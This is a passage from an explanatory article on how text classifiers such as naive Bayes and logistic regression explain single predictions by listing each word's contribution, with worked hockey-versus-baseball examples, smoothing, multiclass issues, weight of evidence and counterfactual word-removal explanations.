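# Explaining a text classifier's individual predictions by listing its most influential features

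## Text classifiers, features and explanations of a single prediction

A text classifier is a program that assigns a category to a piece of text, such as a spam filter or the part of an email program that sorts messages into folders by topic. Suppose an email program files a message under "Hockey" and the user asks why. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a prototype, EluciDebug, that responds with a few words from the message. Each word appears in the colour of the folder it supports, and stronger evidence appears in larger type. For example, "stanley" (hockey's championship trophy is the Stanley Cup) is larger than "tiger". A bar chart underneath compares the sizes of the two folders, Hockey and Baseball, which also affect the prediction. The bottom of the panel shows how the words and folder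 sizes together determine how certain the classifier is.

Such an answer is a machine-generated explanation, in which the system itself gives the reasons for a prediction. A list of the words that most influenced the prediction is simpler than the word cloud. The list starts with the most influential word, and the reader can ask to see the remaining words.

People want these explanations for different purposes. Kulesza and colleagues had in mind an engineer who wants a colleague's messages about hockey in one folder and his messages about their project in another. If she can see which words the classifier relies on, she can correct them directly, instead of refiling messages and hoping that the program learns to sort by topic rather than sender. Szafron, Greiner and colleagues wrote *Explaining Naïve Bayes Classifications* for biologists, who may be reluctant to accept a program's label for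 a protein without seeing the reasons for it. While studying the explanation of a prediction about a bacterial sequence, one of their colleagues discovered that three of the yeast training examples were mislabeled.

### From a text to a probability

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a set of categories, called classes. The class it assigns is its prediction. Some classifiers follow rules that people wrote, but most learn from examples. In training, an algorithm uses texts that people have already labeled with their correct classes to derive a way of classifying new texts.

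The algorithm works on features, which are properties of the text, most often the presence or count of a word. A program usually obtains them by reducing the text to a bag of words, which keeps how often each word occurs and discards the word order. In *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) reduce a short film review to a table of counts: "it" six times, "I" five times, "love" and "recommend" once each.

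A probabilistic text classifier gives each class a probability, for example 70 per cent for junk mail and 30 per cent for ordinary mail. Naive Bayes, which EluciDebug uses and which much of the early work on explanation studied, calculates its probabilities from counts. It starts with the prior, the probability of a class before the classifier considers any words in the text. If three quarters of the training messages are about hockey, the prior for hockey is three quarters. The classifier then adjusts that probability for each word in the text, according to how much more common the word is in one class than in the other.

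Jurafsky and Martin work through an example small enough to follow by hand. The training set is five one-line film reviews, three negative and two positive, so the odds start at 3 to 2 in favour of negative. The new review is "predictable with no fun". The classifier ignores "with" because it doesn't occur in the training set. "Predictable" and "no" each occur once, only in negative reviews, and "fun" occurs once, in a positive review. A standard adjustment prevents a word that is missing from one class from reducing that class's probability to zero. With this adjustment, "predictable" and "no" each multiply the odds of a negative review by about 1.7, and "fun" multiplies them by about 0.43. The resulting probability that the review is negative is roughly 65 per cent.

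That is the right answer, even though the classifier counted "fun" in the reviewer's phrase "no fun" as evidence of a good review. It did so because a bag of words doesn't record which words were next to each other. An accurate explanation of the prediction therefore has to list "fun" on the positive side. Jurafsky and Martin describe a common fix that changes the model, and therefore the explanation. It adds a prefix to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "fun" after "no" becomes a separate feature with its own count.

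Programs do the multiplication in logarithms, which turns it into addition. The usual scale is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one class's probability to the other's. On this scale, a prediction is the sum of one term for the prior and one for each word in the text. The model is "naive" because it treats the words as independent evidence once the class is fixed. For example, "Stanley" and "Cup" tend to appear together in hockey messages, but naive Bayes counts them as separate evidence.

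Logistic regression, the other standard model of this type, also adds up a number for each word. Naive Bayes gets these numbers by counting each word separately, while logistic regression adjusts them all together until the sum separates the training classes as well as possible. Two words that always occur together can therefore share the weight. Jurafsky and Martin note that models trained this way are often more accurate than naive Bayes and hence more common in practice. Predictions from both models can be explained in much the same way, because each word has its own term in the sum, which a program can display. A neural network does not provide such a sum, so word lists for neural classifiers need other methods.

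### Explaining one prediction and explaining a model

A trained model attaches a number to each feature for each class. This number is the feature's weight, and it is the same for every text. A feature's contribution is how far it moved one particular prediction. In the simplest case the contribution of a word is its weight times the number of times it occurs in the text, so a word with an enormous weight contributes nothing to a message that does not contain it. (Some models also count the absence of a word as evidence.)

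The difference is easy to see in LIBRA, a naive Bayes book recommender from the late 1990s that Mooney and Roy describe in *Content-Based Book Recommending Using Learning for Text Categorization*. LIBRA learned from one reader's ratings to classify books as liked or disliked. Mooney and Roy print two lists. One gives the twenty features with the largest weights in a reader's profile for science books, headed by the surname "Zubrin" with a weight of 9.85. The other gives the twenty features that contributed most to the recommendation of a single book, David Deutsch's *The Fabric of Reality*, headed by "multiverse" with a contribution of 75.12. "Zubrin" is missing from the second list, evidently because it does not occur in the description of Deutsch's book. The weight of "multiverse" was too small for the first list, and the word must have occurred at least ten times in the description to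 contribute so much. Only "Smolin" appears in both lists, with the same figure of 9.39, so it occurred once. The second list also contains "okay" and "one", which few readers would give as reasons for liking the book.

A list of weights therefore explains a model, whereas explaining a single prediction takes a list of contributions. Szafron and colleagues show how confusing the two can make an explanation worse. Their system, Proteome Analyst, predicts a protein's function from descriptive terms, which it treats much as other classifiers treat words. Three of the terms attached to their example protein, "atp-binding", "hydrolase" and "transmembrane", rank among the most informative in the model, but none was among the five that best accounted for this protein's label. When the researchers displayed highly informative terms instead, two of them, "atp-binding" and "hydrolase", favoured the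 runner-up class, and the display combined most of the evidence behind the label into a single bar for everything else.

The gap is wider in more complicated models, because a feature's effect can vary from case to case. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to predict which chemical compounds cause mutations. One chemical group, the epoxide, generally pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic" but had almost no effect in steroids, which agrees with what chemists already knew and which no single weight could express. LIBRA and Proteome Analyst had already explained individual predictions with naive Bayes, so Baehrens and colleagues went too far when they wrote that decision trees were the only existing method able to do this.

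### Two selections of features

A large collection of messages contains thousands of different words, and few people will read a list that long, so an explanation has to leave out most of the words. An algorithm can select features when it builds the model, by deciding which words the model may use, and also when it prepares the explanation, by deciding which of the words the model used to show the reader. A machine-selected feature is one that an algorithm, rather than a person, chose at either point.

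The two selections are independent, and systems combine them in different ways. EluciDebug relies on the first. Before the user interacts with it, the program picks the ten words with the highest information gain, a measure of how much knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about the class. With so few features, the display can show all of them. Proteome Analyst relies on the second. Its model has 1,259 features, and the initial explanation shows five.

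*A Personal News Agent that Talks, Learns and Explains* describes News Dude, an agent that read news stories aloud. Billsus and Pazzani chose about 200 words by hand for its model of long-term interests, including names of countries and terms for crime, technology and sport. The program selected words only to explain its scores. When asked about a story that this model had scored, it named the three words that had influenced the score most. Two years earlier, the same researchers had built Syskill & Webert, a web-page recommender that identified informative words automatically and learned from those (Pazzani and Billsus, 1997).

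When a word is missing from an explanation, the reader can't tell which of the two selections removed it. Suppose a hockey message mentions the playoffs, but the explanation does not include the word. The model may have used "playoffs" but ranked it just below the cutoff, in which case the word did affect the prediction and a longer list would show it. Or the model may never have had "playoffs" among its features, in which case the word had no effect and lengthening the list would not reveal it. The first case calls for a better display, and the second for a different model.

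Kulesza and colleagues judge explanations by soundness and completeness. Soundness is how accurately an explanation describes the model, and completeness is how much of what the model used it covers. They point out that presenting a model of 10,000 features as if it used only the ten most telling ones makes the explanation less complete. If the model itself is restricted to ten features, the explanation can cover them all. But because completeness is relative to the model, an explanation can be perfectly sound and complete and still omit most of what the message contains, if feature selection has already discarded it.

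### Origins and present use

According to Jurafsky and Martin, M. E. Maron devised naive Bayes in 1961 to assign documents to subject categories. Work on explaining its predictions began in earnest in the 1990s, and not always with text. An early example is Kononenko's 1993 article on medical diagnosis. In April 1997 the computer maker Silicon Graphics filed a patent, with Becker, Kohavi and colleagues as inventors, for a tool that visualised the evidence behind a classifier. It could sort attributes and had a slider that hid the less important ones, so the user already controlled the second selection. The company's data-mining suite, MineSet, included such a tool, the Evidence Visualizer. Možina (2004) replaced its pie and bar charts with a nomogram, a diagram of rulers from which the user reads the effect of each value. Poulin (2006), in *Visual Explanation of Evidence with Additive Classifiers*,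 extended the approach of Proteome Analyst to logistic regression and to linear support vector machines, which also add up weighted features.

The users of these tools were mostly analysts and scientists. From about 2010, a group centred on Oregon State University turned to people with no training in machine learning. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, built a program for labelling segments of research transcripts that showed its most influential features first and the full list on request. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, let email users ask questions about the classifier from a menu. The researchers generated every question their grammar allowed, discarded those that made no sense for the task, and kept nine. Most are about the classifier's decisions, such as why a message will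 go to one folder and not another, but one, "Why aren't all important words shown?", is about the explanation itself.

The published systems include more prototypes than products. MineSet was a commercial package and Proteome Analyst a working web service for biologists, but EluciDebug, News Dude and LIBRA were research systems. The underlying classifiers are still taught. Jurafsky and Martin's draft of January 2026 covers naive Bayes and logistic regression, with tasks that include spam detection, sentiment analysis and identifying a text's language or author. Any such model that adds up evidence word by word can list each word's contribution with little extra computation. Research on the idea has also continued since the early systems. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) adapted the older notion of "weight of evidence" to problems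 with many features and many classes. Weight of evidence is a logarithmic measure of how strongly a finding favours one hypothesis over another. For a single word and two classes, it is the quantity that naive Bayes explanations had been displaying since the 1990s.

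## How much each word contributed to a prediction

The sum that a naive Bayes program computes, with one term for the prior and one for each word, follows from Bayes' rule, the theorem for reasoning from evidence back to its possible causes. For a message d and the class "hockey", the rule is:

P(hockey | d) = P(hockey) × P(d | hockey) / P(d)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(d | hockey) is the probability that a hockey message would be this particular one. Dividing the equation by the matching one for baseball cancels P(d), which is the same in both:

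P(hockey | d) / P(baseball | d) = P(hockey) / P(baseball) × P(d | hockey) / P(d | baseball)

The left side is the odds of hockey against baseball. The priors on the right come from counting training messages. P(d | hockey) is harder, because hardly any message occurs twice and there is nothing to count. The multinomial version of naive Bayes, the usual one for text, gets round this by treating a message as a series of independent draws from the words of its class. The probability of the message is then the product of the probabilities of its words, and a word that occurs twice enters twice. The full formula, which McCallum and Nigam, in *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification*, set out, also has factors for the length of the message and the number of ways of ordering its words. They assume that length does not depend on the class, so these factors cancel as well.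 Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

log-odds = log(P(hockey) / P(baseball)) + Σ count(w) × log(P(w | hockey) / P(w | baseball))

The symbol Σ means that the program adds up the expression after it for every word w in the message. P(w | hockey) is w's share of all the words in the hockey training messages. The logarithm of the ratio is the word's weight, so each term in the sum is that word's contribution, positive if it favours hockey and negative if it favours baseball.

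### A worked example

Suppose 60 per cent of the training messages are about hockey and 40 per cent about baseball. A new message contains five words from the classifier's vocabulary, one of them twice.

| | Count | Share of hockey words | Share of baseball words | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | | 1.5 | +0.41 |
| stanley | 1 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 8 | +2.08 |
| ice | 1 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3 | +1.10 |
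| player | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 | 0 |
| pitch | 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| season | 2 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.67, twice | −0.81 |

The contributions add up to 1.16 (1.17 from the rounded figures). Raising e to that power gives odds of 3.2 to 1 in favour of hockey, which is a probability of 76 per cent (3.2 divided by 4.2). Multiplying the ratios gives the same odds.

"Player" is the most common of the five words in hockey messages, but it contributes nothing because it is just as common in baseball messages. "Season" is weak evidence for baseball, at −0.41 per occurrence, and counts for more here only because it occurs twice. Jurafsky and Martin describe a variant, binary naive Bayes, that counts each word at most once per text and often does better at judging whether a review is favourable. With the same word probabilities, that variant would give the message an 83 per cent probability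 of being about hockey.

The prior belongs in the explanation along with the words. If 80 per cent of the training messages were about baseball, the prior would contribute −1.39 instead of +0.41. The five words would contribute the same amounts as now, but the probability of hockey would be 35 per cent and the message would go to the baseball folder.

Log-odds are less familiar than percentages, but a word's contribution in log-odds stays the same whatever else the message contains, while its effect in percentage points varies. Removing "stanley" from the example would cut the odds by a factor of 8 and lower the probability from 76 to 29 per cent. In a message with odds of 64 to 1, removing it would also cut the odds by a factor of 8, but the probability would fall only from 98 to 89 per cent.

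### Smoothing

The shares in the table come from counts, with an adjustment. Suppose that the hockey training messages contain 10,000 words in all, the baseball messages also contain 10,000, and the vocabulary has 2,000 different words. "Stanley" occurs 95 times in the hockey messages and 11 times in the baseball messages. The most common adjustment, add-one smoothing, is:

P(w | class) = (count of w in the class + 1) / (all words in the class + size of the vocabulary)

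For "stanley" this gives 96/12,000, or 0.008, and 12/12,000, or 0.001.

Smoothing matters most for rare words. Suppose "zamboni", the machine that resurfaces an ice rink, occurs three times in the hockey messages and never in the baseball messages. Without smoothing, its probability in baseball would be zero and its contribution infinite, so a single occurrence would outweigh any number of baseball words. Add-one smoothing reduces the ratio to 4 and the contribution to 1.39.

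The number added to each count does not have to be one. If it is 0.1, the contribution of "zamboni" rises to 3.43, while that of "stanley" rises only from 2.08 to 2.15. "Zamboni" would then rank above "stanley" in an explanation of a message that contained both, even though the training messages are the same. Few readers would guess that this setting had determined the order. For Proteome Analyst, Szafron and colleagues instead added the class's share of the training examples to each count.

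In their protein data, a term's contribution can conflict with the raw counts. The term "magnesium" occurs in 13 training proteins of the class "energy metabolism" and in only 7 of the class for fatty-acid metabolism, but it favours fatty-acid metabolism because that class has about 60 training examples and energy metabolism has about 225. A biologist who looked up the counts might well conclude that the explanation was wrong, so the researchers split each bar in their chart into a part for the count and a part for the size of the class.

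### Words that are absent

The multinomial sum covers only the words that occur in a message. In the Bernoulli version of naive Bayes, every word in the vocabulary is a yes-or-no feature, so the absence of a word is also evidence. The probabilities have a different meaning here. Let p be the proportion of hockey messages that contain the word at least once, and q the same proportion for baseball. A word that is present contributes log(p / q), however often it occurs. A word that is absent contributes:

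log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Smoothing again keeps the probabilities away from zero and one. It adds one to the number of messages containing the word and two to the number of messages in the class, because the feature has two possible values.

Suppose "goalie" occurs in 30 per cent of hockey messages and 1 per cent of baseball messages. Its presence contributes +3.40 and its absence −0.35. Presence typically contributes more than absence because most messages on any subject lack most of the words associated with it. For a word that occurs in 2 per cent of hockey messages and 1 per cent of baseball messages, absence contributes only −0.01, but a vocabulary can contain tens of thousands of such words, and their combined contribution can matter. A full explanation of a Bernoulli prediction lists every word in the vocabulary, which would mean 42,191 entries for the newsgroup posts that McCallum and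 Nigam used.

The program can shorten the list to the words a message contains. It starts with the log-odds of a message that contains none of the words, which is the same for every message. Then, for each word in the message, it adds the word's contribution when present minus its contribution when absent. "Goalie" would then contribute 3.40 − (−0.35) = 3.75. The prediction does not change and the sum is still exact, so two correct explanations of the same prediction can give "goalie" different figures.

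Proteome Analyst uses both the presence and absence of features, but absence mattered little. When Szafron and colleagues displayed two absent terms, "activator" and "acyltransferase", each term's bar was almost the same length for the predicted class as for every other class. This finding depends on the features being rare. A protein has, on average, only 6.2 of the model's 1,259 features, and absence could matter more in a classifier that uses a few dozen common words.

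McCallum and Nigam compared the accuracy of the two versions on five collections of web pages, newsgroup posts and news articles. The multinomial version made 27 per cent fewer errors on average. On the newsgroup posts its best accuracy was 85 per cent, against 74 per cent for the Bernoulli version. The Bernoulli version did better with small vocabularies and was slightly more accurate on a set of university web pages, with 87 per cent against 86. For most text, then, the multinomial version is more accurate and also gives the shorter explanation.

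### Logistic regression

Logistic regression produces a sum of the same shape:

log-odds = intercept + Σ weight(w) × value(w)

A word's value is usually its count, or 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The intercept is the log-odds for a text in which every feature is zero. A program can display the products of weight and value the same way as naive Bayes contributions, but they mean something different because the weights are trained jointly. Joint training keeps related words from being counted twice, as O'Connor (2020) notes in the lecture slides *Logistic Regression Classifiers*.

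Anyone can check a naive Bayes weight by counting how often the word occurs in each class. A logistic regression weight is the change in the log-odds when the word's count goes up by one and every other feature stays the same. It depends on which other features the model has, so it can't be checked this way.

A word's weights in naive Bayes and logistic regression can even have opposite signs. Suppose half of all hockey messages contain both "stanley" and "cup", and the other half contain neither. A tenth of baseball messages mention a cup of coffee, and none contain "stanley". "Cup" is five times as common in hockey messages, so naive Bayes counts it in favour of hockey. In logistic regression, "stanley" already accounts for the hockey messages that contain "cup". Among the messages without "stanley", only baseball messages contain "cup", so "cup" gets a negative weight, which counts towards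 baseball. An explanation that listed "cup" as evidence for baseball in a message about the Stanley Cup would describe the logistic regression model accurately, though a reader would probably take it for a mistake.

According to Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, the two kinds of contribution would have the same meaning if the intercept equaled the prior log-odds and the weights did not reflect any interaction between features. Real text rarely meets those conditions.

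### ExplainD

ExplainD, a framework Poulin presented in 2006, uses one display for every classifier that adds up evidence feature by feature. For a linear support vector machine, the total is a score rather than a log-odds. The display shows the decision and the evidence for and against it. Users can also change a feature's value to see whether the decision would change, which is easy to compute because only one term in the sum is different. Where possible, they can trace evidence back to the training data. This is simple for naive Bayes, where each weight comes from a few counts, but much harder for logistic regression, where every training example affects every weight.

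In a review of related work, *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) notes that ExplainD handles only two classes and still needs experiments to evaluate it. The two-class limit is inherent in the method, because the sum compares exactly two alternatives.

### More than two classes

With three or more folders, naive Bayes computes a total for each one and picks the folder with the highest. Each word adds the logarithm of a small probability to a folder's total, such as −4.83 for "stanley" in the hockey folder. That figure shows how much the word contributed to the prediction only when the program compares it with the word's figure for another folder, and someone has to decide which other folder to use.

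Whether a word counts for or against hockey can depend on which folder hockey is compared with. Suppose the user adds a folder for figure skating, and "ice" makes up 0.012 of the words in it. "Ice" still contributes +1.10 to hockey when the comparison is with baseball, but −0.69 when it is with figure skating.

Szafron and colleagues draw one bar per class so that the reader can compare any two. In their main example, the classifier gives "transport and binding proteins" a probability of 0.774 and the runner-up, "cellular processes", 0.188. The odds between them are about 4 to 1, or about 2 units on the base-2 logarithmic scale they use. The feature "inner membrane" favours the top class over the runner-up by 2.7 units, more than the whole difference. Another feature, "ipr001757", favours the runner-up by 1.0 unit. It is still among the five features shown because the program selects features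 by adding up how much each one favours the top class over each of the other classes, and "ipr001757" favours the top class over most of them.

Comparing the predicted class with all the others together requires an additional assumption, as Lemaire and Clérot (2026) note in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*. Naive Bayes treats words as independent within each class. For the comparison to be a simple sum, the words must also be independent within the combined group of other classes, and usually they are not.

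A small example shows the size of the error. Suppose the other folders are Baseball and Recipes, equally common. "Player" and "coach" each make up 0.005 of the words in Hockey, 0.010 in Baseball and 0.001 in Recipes. Each word's average share in the other two folders is 0.0055, so each appears to be slight evidence against hockey, at −0.10. Together they would multiply the odds of hockey by 0.83. The model actually multiplies them by 0.50, because a message outside Hockey that contains "player" almost certainly comes from Baseball, where "coach" is also common.

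### Weight of evidence

Every contribution in naive Bayes is based on the logarithm of a ratio, known as the weight of evidence. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the idea in 1878, and the statistician I. J. Good popularised it from 1950. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of a fever that doubles the odds that a patient has flu. The weight of evidence is log 2, or 0.69, whether flu is rare or common. Good also showed that, apart from a constant factor, it is the only measure that depends solely on how probable the evidence is with and without the hypothesis, determines the new probability when combined with the prior, and adds up over separate pieces of evidence.

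Alvarez-Melis and colleagues built a method on this measure that handles many classes by eliminating them in stages. They took the idea from research suggesting that people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another, and do so in small steps. To explain a diagnosis of flu, the program first gives the evidence for viral diseases over bacterial ones, then for flu over other viral diseases. If the classes have no natural grouping, the program looks for a split that the evidence strongly supports and that rules out about half of the remaining classes, so a hundred classes take about seven steps. Each step shows the prior separately from the evidence.

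The method also avoids the extra independence assumption. It computes the weight of each feature given the features that came before it, so the total is correct even when one side of the comparison is a group of classes. However, the individual weights can depend on the order of the features. In the example with Baseball and Recipes, whichever of "player" and "coach" comes first receives −0.10 and the other receives −0.61, although the two words have identical probabilities. The total, −0.70, is correct in either order. When naive Bayes compares two single classes, the order doesn't affect the weights, because the words are independent within each class.

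Many classifiers do not compute the probability of a feature given a class. For these, the researchers fit a second model to the classifier's predictions and use it to estimate the probabilities, so the explanation is also an estimate. They tested the estimates on artificial data and found that they improved with more samples and worsened with more features. However, both the classifier and the second model were naive Bayes, so the test did not measure how accurate the estimates are for other kinds of classifier.

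#### What users made of it

For their user study, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recruited ten people who work with machine learning. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the participants used the tool to answer questions about a classifier that sorted news articles into six categories, such as "Lifestyle" and "Business". The classifier used 59 features of each article, such as its length and links. It was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so the weights of evidence were estimates.

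Seven of the ten participants had trouble with the prior. They spent an average of a third of their tutorial time on it, and most then ignored it or used it incorrectly. This fits the base rate fallacy, a well-known tendency to neglect how common something is when judging a particular case. In the main task, participants still correctly answered questions for which the prior was relevant, perhaps because the display had already combined it with the evidence. Two participants gave wrong answers after confusing negative weights of evidence with negative feature values.

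The step-by-step explanations worked better. Seven of the ten participants correctly answered questions about why the classifier had not chosen certain categories, and one compared the explanation to a "story of how the prediction was made". Participants often switched between individual features and groups of related features, and asked for an easier way to do so. The study shows that trained people could use these explanations, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have done worse with others.

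Le and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which members of the public judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. A naive Bayes model supplied weights of evidence for six features of the house. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third group also saw no prediction, but could compare the evidence for all three price ranges. The third group's judgments were more accurate than those of the other groups. Its members were less likely than the people who saw the prediction to follow the model when it was wrong, and slightly more likely to depart from it when it was right. Hiding the prediction cannot explain the whole improvement, because the second group did not see it either and was less accurate. Showing the evidence for every class seems to help in itself, at least with three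 classes and six features.

In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) found only a few studies that use weight of evidence to explain AI systems, including work on images and on inferring an agent's goal from its actions.

### What is exact, and what it is relative to

Two-class naive Bayes and two-class logistic regression compute a prediction by adding each feature's contribution to the prior or the intercept, so a program can list these contributions without estimating them, and they are the same on every run. More complicated models usually require estimates. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, often rely on random sampling, so a second run on the same input can produce different figures. Conti and colleagues use weight of evidence to measure how consistently repeated runs pick out the same features.

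Even an exact list of contributions depends on the starting point. The contributions in the hockey example start from zero, so an absent word contributes nothing. SHAP starts from the average text instead, and estimates Shapley values, a measure from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the result when the feature joins each possible subset of the others. The number of subsets is normally enormous, but in naive Bayes the change is the same for all of them, as Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023) showed in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*. The Shapley value is then the feature's contribution to this prediction minus its average contribution across the data.

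If messages contain "season" 0.5 times on average, its average contribution is −0.20. In the hockey example, where the word occurs twice, its Shapley value is therefore −0.61 instead of −0.81. In a message without the word, the value is +0.20, because lacking a typical baseball word is mild evidence for hockey compared with the average message. Lemaire and Clérot prove that with two classes, the two measures differ only by a constant for each feature. This constant varies between features, so the strongest word by one measure may not be the strongest by the other.

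An exact breakdown of a prediction also does not show whether the model is right. McCallum and Nigam point out that naive Bayes can classify well even when its probabilities are poor, since with two classes the prediction depends only on the sign of the total. The contributions in the example account for all of the 76 per cent, but this does not mean that 76 out of 100 such messages would be about hockey.

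## Sorting the features, cutting the list and revealing the rest

After a program calculates what each word contributed to a prediction, it has to sort the words, decide how many to show and give the reader a way to see the rest. Each choice affects what the reader concludes, even when every figure shown is correct.

### Sorting the words

The hockey message from the worked example contains five different words. A program could sort them by how common each word is in hockey messages, by how strongly each word supports hockey, or by the size of each contribution regardless of direction.

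| Position | Frequency in hockey messages | Support for hockey | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player (0.010) | stanley (+2.08) | stanley (+2.08) |
| 2 | stanley (0.008) | ice (+1.10) | pitch (−1.61) |
| 3 | ice (0.006) | player (0) | ice (+1.10) |
| 4 | season (0.004) | season (−0.81) | season (−0.81) |
| 5 | pitch (0.001) | pitch (−1.61) | player (0) |

Sorting by frequency puts "player" first, although it contributed nothing. A naive Bayes program stores these frequencies, so a programmer could easily display them by mistake. If a classifier keeps words such as "the" and "of", they would top the list for nearly every message, whichever folder the program chose.

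Sorting by support suits a reader who wants to know why the message went to the hockey folder. "Stanley" and "ice" lead, and the words that favour baseball come last, so shortening the list removes them first. A reader who saw only the top two words would not know that the message contained evidence for baseball.

Sorting by size puts "pitch" second. This order shows more clearly how close the decision was, but the display then has to mark which class each word supports, as EluciDebug does by printing words in the colour of the matching folder. Without a colour or a sign, readers would mistake "pitch" for a reason to choose hockey.

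Sorting by weight instead of contribution would misplace a repeated word. If the message contained "season" six times, the word would contribute −2.43, more than any other, and the message would go to the baseball folder. A list sorted by the size of the weights would still put "season" fourth.

The prior, at +0.41, would rank between "season" and "player" by size. EluciDebug shows folder sizes in a separate chart, which avoids ranking the prior among the words.

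### Choosing how many words to show

The simplest rule is to show a fixed number of features. News Dude named three words, and Proteome Analyst showed five features. Stumpf's *Making Human-Centred Machine Intelligence Intelligible* describes an email program that listed the top ten keywords for a message and highlighted them in its text. A fixed number keeps explanations about the same length, but one message's classification may depend on a single word and another's on forty.

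A program can instead show enough words to cover a set share of the evidence. It has to ignore the signs when it adds up the evidence, because otherwise a word's share can exceed 100 per cent. For example, "stanley" contributes 2.08 to a net total of 1.16, which is 179 per cent. With the signs ignored, the five words contribute 5.60 in total. Of this, "stanley" accounts for 37 per cent, "stanley" and "pitch" for 66 per cent, and those two and "ice" for 86 per cent, so a rule that covered 80 per cent of the evidence would show three words. If the program counted only the evidence for hockey, the same rule would show "stanley" and "ice" and neither of the words that favour baseball.

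The share rule adapts to the message, but it produces long lists when the evidence comes from many weak words. It also doesn't show which words the decision depended on, because the size of a word's contribution alone doesn't determine whether removing the word would change the label.

### Removing words until the label changes

In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost define an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal from the document changes the predicted class. "Minimal" means that removing only some of these words does not change the class.

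In the hockey message, the only such set is "stanley" by itself. Removing it lowers the odds of hockey from 3.2 to 0.4. Removing "ice" lowers them to 1.07, which just keeps the message in the hockey folder, and removing "pitch" or "season" raises them. "Ice" therefore appears in no explanation of this kind, even though it tripled the odds. If the training set had contained equal numbers of hockey and baseball messages, the odds would have been 2.1. Removing "ice" would then also have moved the message out of the hockey folder, giving it two one-word explanations.

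Many companies don't want their advertisements to appear on web pages with adult content, so Martens and Provost studied a classifier that blocks advertisements on pages it judges to be adult. When someone asks why the classifier blocked a page, the ten words with the largest contributions show the strongest evidence, but the decision may have depended on fewer or more than ten. For classifiers that add up evidence word by word, Martens and Provost recommend showing just enough of the top words that removing them would change the class.

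#### How the search works

Testing every combination of words is rarely practical. A document with 100 different words has 161,700 combinations of three words and more than 75 million combinations of five. Martens and Provost use a shortcut, which they call SEDC:

1. The program removes each word on its own and runs the classifier again. If the class changes, that word is an explanation.
2. From the removals that did not change the class, it takes the one that lowered the score most. It then tries removing that word together with each of the others.
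3. It continues in this way, always extending the combination that has lowered the score most. It skips any combination that contains an explanation it has already found.
4. It stops after a set number of rounds, 30 in the published version.

The search needs only the classifier's score, so it works with neural networks and other models whose calculations do not split into one term per word. Its running time depends on the length of the document, not the size of the vocabulary.

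For a model that adds up one term per word, the search removes words from the top of the list until the class changes. Martens and Provost prove that, with two classes, no explanation can be shorter than the first one this search finds. If that explanation contains five words, removing the four strongest did not change the class, and removing any other four could not have lowered the score more. There is no such guarantee for more complicated models or for systems that combine several classifiers to choose among many classes.

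#### Results

Martens and Provost tested the search on 25,706 web pages, half of them adult, with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. Their linear support vector machine classified 96 per cent of the test pages correctly. With explanations limited to 30 words, the search found one for 84 per cent of the pages it tried to explain, and the shortest explanation for a page averaged 15 words. The search usually took a few seconds, but it took almost three minutes for a nonlinear model, mostly because that model was slower.

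The words differed greatly from page to page. The explanations for 100 pages contained 810 different words, some of them Spanish. Words such as "welcome" and "enter" looked odd at first, but they often occur on the entrance pages of adult sites. A single list of the words with the largest weights would have needed more than 2,000 entries to explain even half of the 100 pages.

Explanations averaged 9 words for pages that the classifier had wrongly labelled as adult, compared with 15 for those it had labelled correctly. In one case, removing just "searches" and "airline" corrected the mistake. The researchers also ran the search on 46 adult pages that the classifier had missed, to find the words that outweighed the adult content, and found an explanation for all of them. For one page the words were "watch" and "bikini", which a list of reasons for the adult label would have omitted.

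On the 20 Newsgroups collection of about 20,000 posts, the explanations were much shorter. The researchers trained a linear classifier for each of seven broad subject groups, and the shortest explanations averaged between 1.8 and 3.1 words. The classifier had put one medical post about organ donation in the group that includes atheism. Removing "atheist" changed the label, and so did removing "god" and "believe" together.

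#### When no set of words will do

Under this rule, more evidence for the label means a longer explanation. A page with forty strong signs of adult content may keep its label after thirty of them are removed, so the search reaches its limit without finding an explanation, even though the prediction is one of the classifier's most certain. Martens and Provost suggest showing the best partial explanation in such cases.

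The rule also fails when the classifier would give an empty document the same label. Suppose a message contains only "stanley" and "ice". The odds of hockey are 36 to 1, and removing both words only lowers them to the prior odds of 1.5 to 1. No removal changes the label, so the rule gives no explanation, although both words are strong evidence. Martens and Provost designed their method for labels that need positive evidence, such as "adult", and set aside the question of why a document receives the default label.

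Some other methods look for the fewest words that are enough to keep the label the same. In the hockey example that number is zero, because the prior alone is enough to produce the label. Luss and Dhurandhar (2021), in *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, encountered the same problem with a neural network trained on 20 Newsgroups. They tried an existing method that deletes words one at a time for as long as the label stays the same. It deleted every word of a medical post that the network had misclassified as being about cars, because the network gave an empty document the same label.

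Luss and Dhurandhar's method produces a series of lists, each a subset of the one before and each enough by itself for the model to give the original label. Over 64 posts, the lists averaged 45, 34, 13 and 7 words. The network had classified one medical post as Christianity, and the final list for that post still included "pregnant", "young", "woman" and "medic". Luss and Dhurandhar think the network may have treated the post as being about abortion.

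### What a short list leaves out

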